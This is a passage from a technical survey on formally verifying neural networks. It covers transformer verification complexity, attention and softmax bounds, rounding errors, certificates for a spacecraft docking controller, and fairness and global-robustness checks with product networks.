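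Isac and colleagues instead place the tolerance on a single output. They add neurons to the network so that its new output can reach 0 exactly when the original query has a violation. For example, if a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 are two conditions for a violation, the added neurons compute −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b), which is 0 if both hold and negative otherwise. The relaxed query is whether the new output can reach −ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. Earlier work showed that this problem is NP-complete for activations with bounded slope, including sigmoid and ReLU. Isac and colleagues leave open how this tolerance relates to errors in the individual neurons.

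### Transformers and inputs of any length

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds another source of difficulty. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token gets a score for every token in the sequence, calculated by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

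softmax(s)ⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The layer then averages information from the tokens using the weights. For a fixed number of tokens, a query about a transformer is still a finite formula, but it contains products and exponentials, so it falls under Tarski's problem. If the number of tokens is unlimited, no single formula of this kind covers every input.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the unlimited case in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. An encoder is a transformer that reads a sequence and returns a result, such as a classification, without generating text. They ask whether a given encoder accepts any sequence. A verifier faces this question when acceptance means that the sequence violates a constraint.

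They prove that no algorithm can always answer it for an idealised class of encoders with these features:

- sequences can have any length, and calculations are exact;
- each token comes with its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i;
- attention uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens;
- small ReLU networks can process the scores and combine the results.

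The proof translates an undecidable tiling problem into a question about such an encoder. Transformers that also have a decoder, which generates text one token at a time, are at least as hard to analyse. In idealised form they can simulate any computer program, so they are also subject to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for deciding what programs compute.

Limiting the length or the precision changes the result. Some of the decidable cases involve NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.

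| Sequence length | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n, with n written as n marks | Any computable | NP-complete |
| At most n, with n written in binary | Any computable | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

The third and fourth rows describe the same task but measure its difficulty against different ways of writing n. The number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits, while a sequence of length 1,000,000 has a million tokens. The completeness results in these rows assume that the class of encoders includes the idealised ones.

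With a fixed number of bits, the position values must eventually repeat, and Sälzer and colleagues use this to show that the problem is decidable even without a length limit. If the positions follow a regular cycle, as they often do in practice, the problem lies in NEXPTIME. Their matching lower bound relies on more general position values, so it doesn't show that every practical design is equally hard. Where NEXPTIME-hardness applies, it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-hardness only makes one unlikely.

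A deployed model has a finite vocabulary, a maximum input length and fixed-width numbers. In principle, a verifier could run it on every possible input, so undecidability does not apply. In practice, there are too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens.

### Bounding attention

Practical verifiers check a narrower property. They take one sentence or image and allow its numerical values to change slightly, so the input length stays fixed. For text, these small changes represent replacing words with synonyms.

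The products in attention are hard to bound because both factors depend on the input. If q and k are both between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k, and the smaller is the tighter bound. But using both bounds for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially, so an earlier verifier always used the same one.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two bounds with a ReLU. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), and verifiers already know how to replace a ReLU with a line. With slope α between 0 and 1, this gives

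qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

Setting α to 0 or 1 recovers the two original bounds. One version of the BuFFeT tool chooses between them by a rule, and another adjusts the slopes until the proof succeeds or the search stops. In 1,400 robustness queries on ten sentiment analysis models, BuFFeT gave tighter results than the earlier verifier in most cases but took longer.

Adjusting the slope cannot remove all the error. At q = k = ½ the product is ¼, but the bound is ½ for every α. Splitting the range of q at ½ makes the bound exact at that point, but gaps remain elsewhere because, as with the sigmoid, no finite number of flat pieces can reproduce the surface.

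Softmax is easier to handle when the verifier has only a range for each score. For this case, *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of a weighted average of the tokens' values. Changing one score while holding the others fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. At the minimum, the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the method only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones.

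For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6, and each exponential e^(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2. There are four places to switch:

| Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 9/3 = 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 18/6 = 3 |

The minimum is 2.4. With K tokens, the method checks K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ. No verifier can prove a better bound from the score ranges alone. But the scores depend on the same input, so some combinations within those ranges may be impossible, and the full verifier can still fail to prove a true constraint.

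Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small attention models. One model distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s using 16 image patches. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the method proved that the model's answer would stay the same for 77.8% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 20.3% for a standard linear approximation. With all ten digits, the method raised the share only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Longer sequences were not always harder to verify, since it raised the share from 46.5% to 92.5% for a 0-versus-1 model with 49 patches. In synthetic tests with random scores, however, the method proved 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. In selected tests, it took less than a tenth of a second per case, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound.

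### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their soundness theorem for real numbers but produced most of their experimental results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to a fixed number of digits. Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network's.

A program can violate a constraint that has been correctly proved over the real numbers, because computers round. Suppose a sigmoid takes an input x between 0 and 20, and the constraint requires its output to be below 1. Over the real numbers the constraint holds, because the sigmoid is always below 1. But at x = 17, e⁻ˣ is about 0.00000004, and adding this to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. A program that computes the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) therefore returns 1, which violates the constraint.

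A tool can protect the verifier's own calculations from rounding error by using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe such a check for their softmax bound. Interval arithmetic would not help in the sigmoid example, because the proof about the real-number function is already correct. Instead, the proof has to leave a margin larger than the deployed network's possible rounding error, or model that rounding.

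Modelling the rounding exactly would also restore the fallback. A sigmoid on 32-bit numbers has at most 2³² different inputs, so a finite number of boxes can reproduce it, and a loop that keeps splitting them must eventually end. But verification can then take much more computation. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying networks with fixed-width arithmetic against constraints on individual bits is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying the same networks over real numbers when every activation is a ReLU.

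## A spacecraft docking controller: guarantees over unlimited time

Most of the networks so far give one answer and stop. A controller runs again and again, and a constraint on it can concern runs of any length. A common test problem is docking in two dimensions, in which a "deputy" spacecraft has to reach a "chief" spacecraft. At each time step, a network receives the deputy's position (x, y) relative to the chief and its velocity (vₓ, v_y), and returns two thrusts, Fₓ and F_y, of up to 1 newton in either direction. The deputy then moves according to

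dvₓ/dt = 2nv_y + 3n²x + Fₓ/m, dv_y/dt = −2nvₓ + F_y/m

where m = 12 kg is its mass and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the chief's orbital rate. If the thrust stays constant during a step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust.

The deputy must satisfy a safety property: it never exceeds a speed limit of 0.2 + 2·n·d metres per second, where d is its distance from the chief in metres. At 10 metres the limit is about 0.22 metres per second. The deputy must also eventually dock, which is a liveness property.

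### A fixed number of steps

One approach is to unroll the system, with one copy of the network for each step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) simulated docking controllers of several sizes, and docking took at least 50 steps on average. For a controller with 40 hidden neurons, a formula for 50 steps contains 2,000 ReLUs and does not cover any later steps.

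Reachability analysis works forwards one step at a time, which avoids building one huge formula. It computes an over-approximation of the states the system can be in after one step, starts the next step from that set, and checks whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state. The approximation errors build up because each later step starts from a set that is already too large.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, compares tools of this kind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, each covering a limited period of the system's behavior, from 0.4 to 40 seconds. CORA settled 21 of its 23 queries, 14 with a proof and seven with a violation, although one proof covers a smaller start region than the benchmark specifies. Dividing the start region into boxes makes the approximation tighter but can take a lot of computation. CROWN-Reach,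 which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, needed 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes for a proof about a quadcopter's altitude that CORA completed in 33 seconds. Training a controller on whole sets of states can reduce the number of boxes. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CROWN-Reach used 25 boxes with such a controller and 640 with an ordinary one.

The docking benchmark requires only that the deputy obey the speed limit for 40 seconds, but it is still unsolved. CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown", and there are no listed results for the other two tools. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct, but CORA's computed sets grow rapidly until they are useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear constraint in the competition. The deputy can also start close to that limit. At the nearest corner of the start region, 99 metres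 from the chief, it can start at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting velocities.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the build-up of error by bounding all the steps together, which preserves information about how later states depend on earlier ones. Its method, CLIPPER, is a form of branch and bound. It can split a ReLU in any step's copy of the controller, or split the range of a state variable at any step to tighten the approximation of the dynamics there. Refinement therefore works for controllers too, but only for a number of steps chosen in advance.

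### One-step conditions

A certificate removes the time limit. It is a function V that gives every state a number, and it works rather like the height of a ball rolling downhill. Let s′ be the state that follows s under the controller. Mandal and colleagues use a *reach-while-avoid certificate*, which needs numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

1. V(s) ≤ β for every starting state s;
2. V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε for every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β;
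3. V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.

The three conditions together guarantee safety. A run starts with V at or below β, and V falls at every step outside the goal, so V never reaches α, the lowest value an unsafe state can have.

The second condition also guarantees that the spacecraft eventually reaches the goal, provided that V has a lowest value ψ. Each step lowers V by at least ε, so the spacecraft must reach the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps. The guarantee ends once it arrives, because the conditions do not constrain steps that begin inside the goal.

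For example, suppose a controlled system moves from x to x′ = 0.5x. It starts with |x| ≤ 1, its goal is |x| ≤ 0.1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. Let V(x) = |x|, β = 1 and α = 2. Each step lowers V by 0.5|x|, which is more than 0.05 outside the goal, so ε = 0.05 satisfies the second condition. V starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the system reaches the goal within 1/0.05 = 20 steps. From x = 1, it needs only four steps, passing through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.0625.

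The goal must have some width here. If it were the single point 0, the drop in V would shrink along with x, so no fixed ε would work. The system would also never reach the goal, since halving a nonzero number never gives 0.

If the controller and V are ReLU networks, each step is linear, and linear inequalities describe the regions, then a violation of any of the three conditions has a finite encoding. Encoding the second condition takes one copy of the controller and two of V, however long the run is. A property about unlimited time therefore becomes a few ordinary verification queries, which the refinement methods in the earlier sections can answer.

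A controller can work even when V violates one of these conditions. Suppose a system moves from (x, y) to (0.5y, 0.5x), and we choose V = |x|. From (0, 1), V rises from 0 to 0.5, which violates the second condition, although every run approaches the origin. The function |x| + |y| halves at every step and works for any small goal around the origin. The counterexample to |x| is not spurious in the CEGAR sense, because V does rise there. A tighter approximation can't remove it, so the certificate has to change.

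### Training the controller and certificate together

Mandal and colleagues use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) to search for a certificate. Their controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and their certificate is a network with two hidden layers of 30.

1. Train a first controller by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in simulated runs.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together until all the sampled states satisfy the conditions.
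3. Use Marabou to search the whole region for a violation.
4. If Marabou finds one, add states near it to the training data and go back to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

During training, V must fall by at least 10⁻⁴ at each sampled state, but Marabou has to prove a drop of only 10⁻⁷, which leaves some room for error between the samples. Conflict reuse, which Elsaleh and colleagues tested on queries from a similar training run, can speed up Marabou's searches.

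The deputy starts at rest anywhere in a square centred on the chief. The goal is a smaller square with sides of 0.7 metres. A state is unsafe if the deputy exceeds the speed limit or is more than a metre outside the start square. Because Marabou needs linear inequalities, Mandal and colleagues replace the curved speed limit with a slightly stricter one made of straight pieces, so a proof for the stricter limit also covers the real one.

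Mandal and colleagues' first improvement, which they call filtering, is a wrapper that gives every goal state the value −10 and every unsafe state the value 1.2, and uses the network only for the remaining states. Since β is 1 and α is only slightly higher, the third condition holds automatically.

The second improvement combines several controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller handles a small start region. The states that its certificate covers then become the goal for a second controller, which starts from a larger region, and so on. The spacecraft switches controllers as it approaches.

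The table shows how many of five runs produced a proof within 12 hours, and how long the successful runs took on average. Where Mandal and colleagues tried several combinations, it shows the one with the lowest average time.

| Start region (metres from the chief along each axis) | Single certificate | With filtering | Combined certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 of 5 (3.0 h) | 5 of 5 (1.4 h) | – |
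| up to 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 h) | – |
| up to 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 h) | 5 of 5 (2.6 h) |
| up to 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.8 h) |
| up to 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2.7 h) |
| up to 11 | – | – | 5 of 5 (7.7 h) |

The last column makes the combined method look more reliable than it is, because the success counts cover only the final stage. For example, the 11-metre result builds on a 3-metre certificate that only two of five runs produced. The times include only the fastest run of each earlier stage.

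The guaranteed docking time is also very long. If V never falls below −10, the bound is 11/10⁻⁷, or 110 million steps, compared with about 50 in most of the simulations. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (October 2026) treats a shorter guaranteed docking time as a goal in its own right. A language model proposes parameters for a simple non-neural controller and its certificate, a verifier checks the conditions, and the search favours candidates with better guarantees. The finished controller runs without the language model.

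### Failed searches and unmodelled forces

When the search for a certificate fails, the controller may still be safe. With filtering alone, all five runs failed for the 4-metre region, yet combined certificates later covered 11 metres. The loop retrains the controller in every round, so these results do not compare methods on one fixed controller. The final proof therefore applies only to the retrained controllers, not to the one that reinforcement learning first produced.

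Sometimes the chosen kind of certificate doesn't exist. For example, *LLM2Cert* (2026) cites a result that some stable systems with polynomial dynamics have no polynomial certificate of stability. Results can also depend on the proof method. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion to the docking study, describes a proof by k-induction that the spacecraft eventually docks. K-induction shows that if a property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. It worked when combined with training designed to make the controller easier to verify, while reachability analysis gave no guarantee.

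A successful proof covers only the modelled dynamics. In the one-dimensional example, suppose an unmodelled force adds 0.06 at every step, giving x′ = 0.5x + 0.06. A system at x = 0.12 then stays there forever, just outside the goal, although the certificate guaranteed arrival within 20 steps. The docking model assumes exact measurements and a fixed mass, and it simplifies orbital motion. It also treats time as a series of steps, so the proof doesn't directly cover the spacecraft's speed between steps.

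Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, model some of these errors. Their certificates show that any two runs of a system converge, even with delays or actuator errors within stated bounds. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test is again inconclusive. Two runs can also converge without settling at any fixed point, so convergence between runs does not guarantee docking.

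The docking controller was unusually easy to verify because Mandal and colleagues had simplified the original design. They replaced its tanh activations with ReLUs, cut each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and reduced the starting distance in the initial training from 150 metres to 5. The unsolved ARCH benchmark has two layers of 256 tanh neurons and starts the deputy at least 99 metres away, so the two results are not directly comparable. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an overview of a research programme that worked on docking, calls this kind of proof state of the art but limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

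### Grouping the states

If a system has finitely many states, the original form of CEGAR can prove safety over unlimited time without a certificate. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applies it to networks that choose from a list of actions in planning problems, where the state consists of integers with fixed ranges. The method groups states that satisfy the same predicates, which are simple conditions such as x ≤ 3. The grouped model includes a move between two groups only if the network would choose it in some state of the first group. Checking each move needs only one copy of the network. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the network is safe for any number of steps.

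A path to an unsafe group can be spurious because its actions can't produce it from any real starting state, as in ordinary CEGAR. It can also be spurious because the network would never select those actions, even if they could produce the path.

Suppose a robot stands on a ledge with positions 0 to 4. It can stay or jump off at any position, and jumping is unsafe. The robot starts at 0, and its network outputs "stay" at positions 0 to 3 and "jump" at 4. If all five positions are in one group, the grouped model allows a jump from the group because the network jumps at 4. This produces a counterexample in which the robot jumps from 0, which is physically possible but doesn't happen because the network outputs "stay" there. Adding the predicate x < 4, where x is the position, separates position 4 from the rest. The robot starts in the group 0 to 3 and no move leads out of it, which proves that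 the robot never jumps.

Vinzent and colleagues call this *witness splitting* because it separates the state on the path from a "witness", a state where the network does choose the action. As in Clarke and colleagues' method, the loop must end because the number of states is finite. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that an earlier version of the method was limited because people had to choose its predicates by hand. Both versions need the network's weights and a formal model of the problem.

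Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 combinations of a problem and a network, including stacking blocks, sliding-tile puzzles and deliveries by truck. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With witness splitting and a 12-hour limit, their tool proved 14 combinations safe, found violations in six and left seven undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, given the same networks encoded as ordinary constraints, proved none safe but found all six violations, three of them faster than Vinzent and colleagues' tool. The tool's safety proofs took from 9 seconds to almost 12 hours, and most of its successful runs needed at most about 80 predicates.

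In most of these problems, impossible paths caused more refinements than the network's choices did. The exception was the delivery problem, where 20 of the 22 rounds for one network involved a path that the network would not have taken.

Docking doesn't fit this method well. The deputy's position and velocity are real numbers, so the proof that the loop ends no longer applies. The method also establishes only safety, not eventual arrival. Mandal and colleagues tried to prove arrival by dividing the deputy's states into a grid and recording which cells can lead to which others. If no path from the start region leaves the grid or forms a cycle outside the goal, the deputy must dock. But cycles appeared even when the deputy always docked and the cells were small, because the controller's behaviour is hard to predict at speeds close to zero. These cycles are spurious, like the traffic light that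 seemed never to return to red. A certificate rules out real cycles directly. V falls at every step outside the goal, so the deputy can't return to a state it has left.

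## Global robustness and fairness: properties that compare runs

The docking constraints concern a single run of a controller, however long it lasts, while fairness compares separate runs. In the loan example from the first section, two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, must get the same decision.

Suppose a lender uses a network that computes the score y = ReLU(x − 0.2g), where x is income on a scale from 0 to 1 and g is 0 or 1 depending on gender. The lender approves scores above 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.6 and g = 1 scores 0.4 and is rejected. That run alone doesn't show unfairness, because a network that rejects everyone would treat both genders alike and still reject this applicant. We can see the violation only by comparing this run with a second one, x = 0.6 and g = 0, which scores 0.6 and leads to approval.

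No single run can violate this fairness requirement, because a network that always gives that run's decision would satisfy it. The requirement is therefore a hyperproperty.

### Two copies of the network

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) turns this hyperproperty into an ordinary verification query by building a product network, which runs two copies of the original side by side on a pair of inputs (x, x′). If a layer of the original has weight matrix W, the matching layer of the product network has W in the top left and bottom right blocks and zeros elsewhere, so the copies don't affect each other.

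The query links the two inputs by requiring |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for each attribute i, where δᵢ is 0 for attributes that must match. Each of these constraints is a pair of linear inequalities. The forbidden outputs are those where the copies give different decisions. In the lending example, an income x violates the property if ReLU(x) > 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.2) ≤ 0.5, which is true of every income above 0.5 and up to 0.7.

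A counterexample is now a pair of applicants, and running the original network on each one confirms it. The refinement methods for ordinary queries therefore work without changes. Khedr and Shoukry used PeregriNN, a verifier that starts from the triangle relaxation and refines it. The method is still sound and complete for ReLU networks.

Encoding two runs doubles the number of ReLUs from n to 2n, which squares the number of possible activation patterns from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. For an ACAS Xu network, the encoding would have 600 ReLUs instead of 300.

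### Certified shares

Khedr and Shoukry tested networks trained on four datasets: Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000), German Credit (credit risk), COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend) and Law School (whether a student will pass the bar exam). The networks had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each (30 for German Credit), so the products had 80 ReLUs in total (120 for German Credit). The verifier checked each combination of categorical attributes separately. The table shows the share of these combinations that the verifier certified as fair between people who differ only in the protected attribute.

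| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law School | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

Each combination of attributes counts equally in these shares, whether it describes many people or none, and a single unfair pair makes a combination fail. A low share therefore doesn't mean that the network treats most people unfairly.

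Fair training adds a penalty based on the product network, an upper bound on how much the output can differ between any two inputs, even dissimilar ones. Reducing the penalty to zero would therefore produce a network that gives everyone the same output. To check for this, Khedr and Shoukry report how often each network gives a positive answer. On Adult, the rate fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%. On Law School, with a stricter fairness property, it fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9%.

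A developer can also satisfy the basic requirement by withholding the protected attribute from the network. Other attributes may still reveal it, as Khedr and Shoukry point out, so a proof of this property rules out only direct dependence on the attribute.

### Why nearby inputs can't always share a class

Global robustness covers every pair of similar inputs, whereas the robustness constraints in earlier sections cover changes to one reference input. The simplest definition requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same class, but only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy it. For example, if inputs range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, then 0 and 0.01 must share a class, as must 0.01 and 0.02, and so on up to 1, which means 0 and 1 must share a class too.

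The stricter property in *CertiFair* has the same problem. It also treats people as similar if their numerical attributes, such as age and weekly working hours, are close. If those attributes vary continuously, small steps connect any two values, so the attributes can't affect the decision within a certified combination. Fair training certified every combination on Adult under this property, so the network's decisions must depend only on categorical attributes. The network was still 82.3% accurate.

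Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid the problem by using the network's confidence, the largest class probability that softmax produces. If the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, every input within ε of x must get the same class as x. Two classes tie for the highest probability where they meet, so the confidence there is at most 0.5. The chain of small steps then passes through inputs that the requirement doesn't cover. With two classes, κ must be above 0.5, since every input off the boundary has a confidence above 0.5.

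A network that is rarely confident satisfies this definition too easily, because the requirement applies to few of its answers. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway.

### Building the comparison into the network

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) handles a wider range of comparisons by adding two small, hand-built networks. An input network generates the inputs to compare, a copy of the original network processes each one, and an output network computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the results satisfy the property. Verifying the hyperproperty then means proving that the combined network never returns a negative number.

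For global robustness, the input network takes an input x and a change t, with every entry of t between −ε and ε. It returns x and x + t, moving any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. This requires only minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can compute exactly.

The output network can avoid the single-class problem in either of two ways.

- It can limit how much the class scores change instead of requiring the same class. If the limit is δ, it returns δ minus the largest change in any score.
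- It can use an extra class that means "not robust here", and accept a pair if either input gets this class or both get the same ordinary class. A strip of the extra class wider than ε can then separate two ordinary classes.

For fairness, the input network produces one version of the applicant for each value of the protected attribute, so an attribute with five values needs five copies of the original network.

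It's easy to get such an encoding wrong. Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example is meant to require that a chosen output never rises when a chosen input rises. Their input network puts the two values of the chosen input in order but lets all the other inputs differ between the copies. If the chosen input is the same in both copies, either copy can count as the higher one, so the outputs must be equal. The output therefore can't depend on any other input, which is a much stronger requirement than monotonicity. Giving both copies the same values for the other inputs would fix the encoding.

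Boetius and Leue didn't test their method, but they suggest α,β-CROWN as a suitable verifier because it already accepts networks with this kind of structure.

### Fairness above a confidence threshold

In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues ran experiments with Marabou on product networks. They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on the same four datasets and reported fairness results for two of those datasets.

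| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | fair | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | fair | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | fair | 171 minutes |

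Marabou can't represent softmax exactly, so the tool approximates it. With two classes the error is negligible, because the confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. With three classes, as in COMPAS, it also depends on the third score. If the top score exceeds the second by d, the confidence is 1/(1 + 2e⁻ᵈ) when the third score equals the second, and approaches 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) as the third score falls. These bounds differ by up to 0.17.

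A counterexample can therefore have a lower confidence than the threshold. When Athavale and colleagues ran the COMPAS network on the counterexample for ethnicity, the network's real confidence was 0.969. So the network can be almost 97% confident about one person and give a different answer for someone who differs only in ethnicity. The tool proves that the network is fair at thresholds above 0.999, though the proof may apply to very few people. The network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969, and the tool can't determine whether it is fair at thresholds in between because it never refines its approximation of softmax.

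The same tool proved that the German Credit network is globally robust above a confidence of 0.75. It found this threshold in 45 seconds with a binary search.

### Tracking the difference between runs

An ordinary verifier approximates the two copies separately, which loses information about how close their values are. Suppose the network is y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the second input x′ is within 0.1 of x. The true outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But the triangle relaxation allows values of ReLU(x) as high as (x + 1)/2, so at x = 0.1 and x′ = 0 the approximated outputs can differ by 0.55.

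Newer tools bound the difference directly. If x − x′ = d and d ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) is between 0 and d, which gives the correct limit of 0.1.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses such bounds in a tool called SABRE. When a bound is inconclusive and the counterexample pair is spurious, SABRE splits on which copy of a neuron has the larger input, instead of whether one copy's ReLU is active. This tightens the bound on the difference but doesn't make it exact, because the outputs can still differ by anything from 0 to d. SABRE can therefore split on every neuron without reaching an answer, which makes it incomplete, though it is still sound.

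Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems about whether similar inputs always get similar scores. The last two columns show how many more problems each kind of splitting solved when the initial bound was inconclusive.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved without splitting | Added by splitting differences | Added by splitting individual ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
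| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

In total, SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39%, within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Splitting individual ReLUs can eventually make the approximation exact, but this rarely helped within these limits. It did better only on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. The image results are not fully global, because both inputs had to lie within a small box around a chosen image, with each pixel changing by less than 5% of its range.

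Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, track differences in a tool called TwoSafe, which refines by splitting the input region. Splitting both inputs at the same point would be unsound. If inputs range from 0 to 1 and the halves are 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the pair 0.48 and 0.52 belongs to neither half, so the verifier would never check it. TwoSafe instead describes a pair within 0.1 of each other as

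x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′

where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. Splitting a at zero gives the overlapping ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, and every allowed pair falls within at least one of them.

The paper also proposes a weaker, symmetric requirement, under which two nearby inputs may get different classes unless the network is confident about both. The 2024 definition is asymmetric because it requires confidence about only one input. Suppose a network's two class scores differ by x, so that the class changes at x = 0. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the network is confident at x = 1.1 but not at x = −0.4. These two inputs therefore violate the asymmetric requirement for ε = 1.5, but not the symmetric one.

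The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each requirement within two hours. The LHC network classifies particles at CERN, and the HAR network recognises physical activities from wearable sensors.

| Network | ReLUs | Largest input change | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
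| HAR | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 tool proved none of these. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported spurious counterexamples. According to the 2026 paper, that tool had handled at most 15 ReLUs, so TwoSafe is a large improvement. However, the permitted changes are tiny. On HAR, 0.001 is one two-thousandth of each input's range. HAR was also easier to verify than its size suggests, probably because its training favoured small weights, which make other verification problems easier too.

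Such tools are less necessary for *CertiFair*'s fairness property, because its pairs differ in only a few attributes and the networks are small. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a SAT solver to check both global robustness and fairness for a different type of network, built from logic gates.

### When a violation is not a finite set of runs

The product construction works for any property whose violation can be shown with a fixed number of runs. Suppose a network compares two job candidates at a time, and it must rank A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. A violation consists of three runs, so the query needs three copies of the network. In general, a property of k runs needs k copies. If each copy has n ReLUs, the query has kn ReLUs and up to 2ᵏⁿ activation patterns. The construction doesn't work for a requirement that two groups have equal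 approval rates, because that requirement concerns probabilities.

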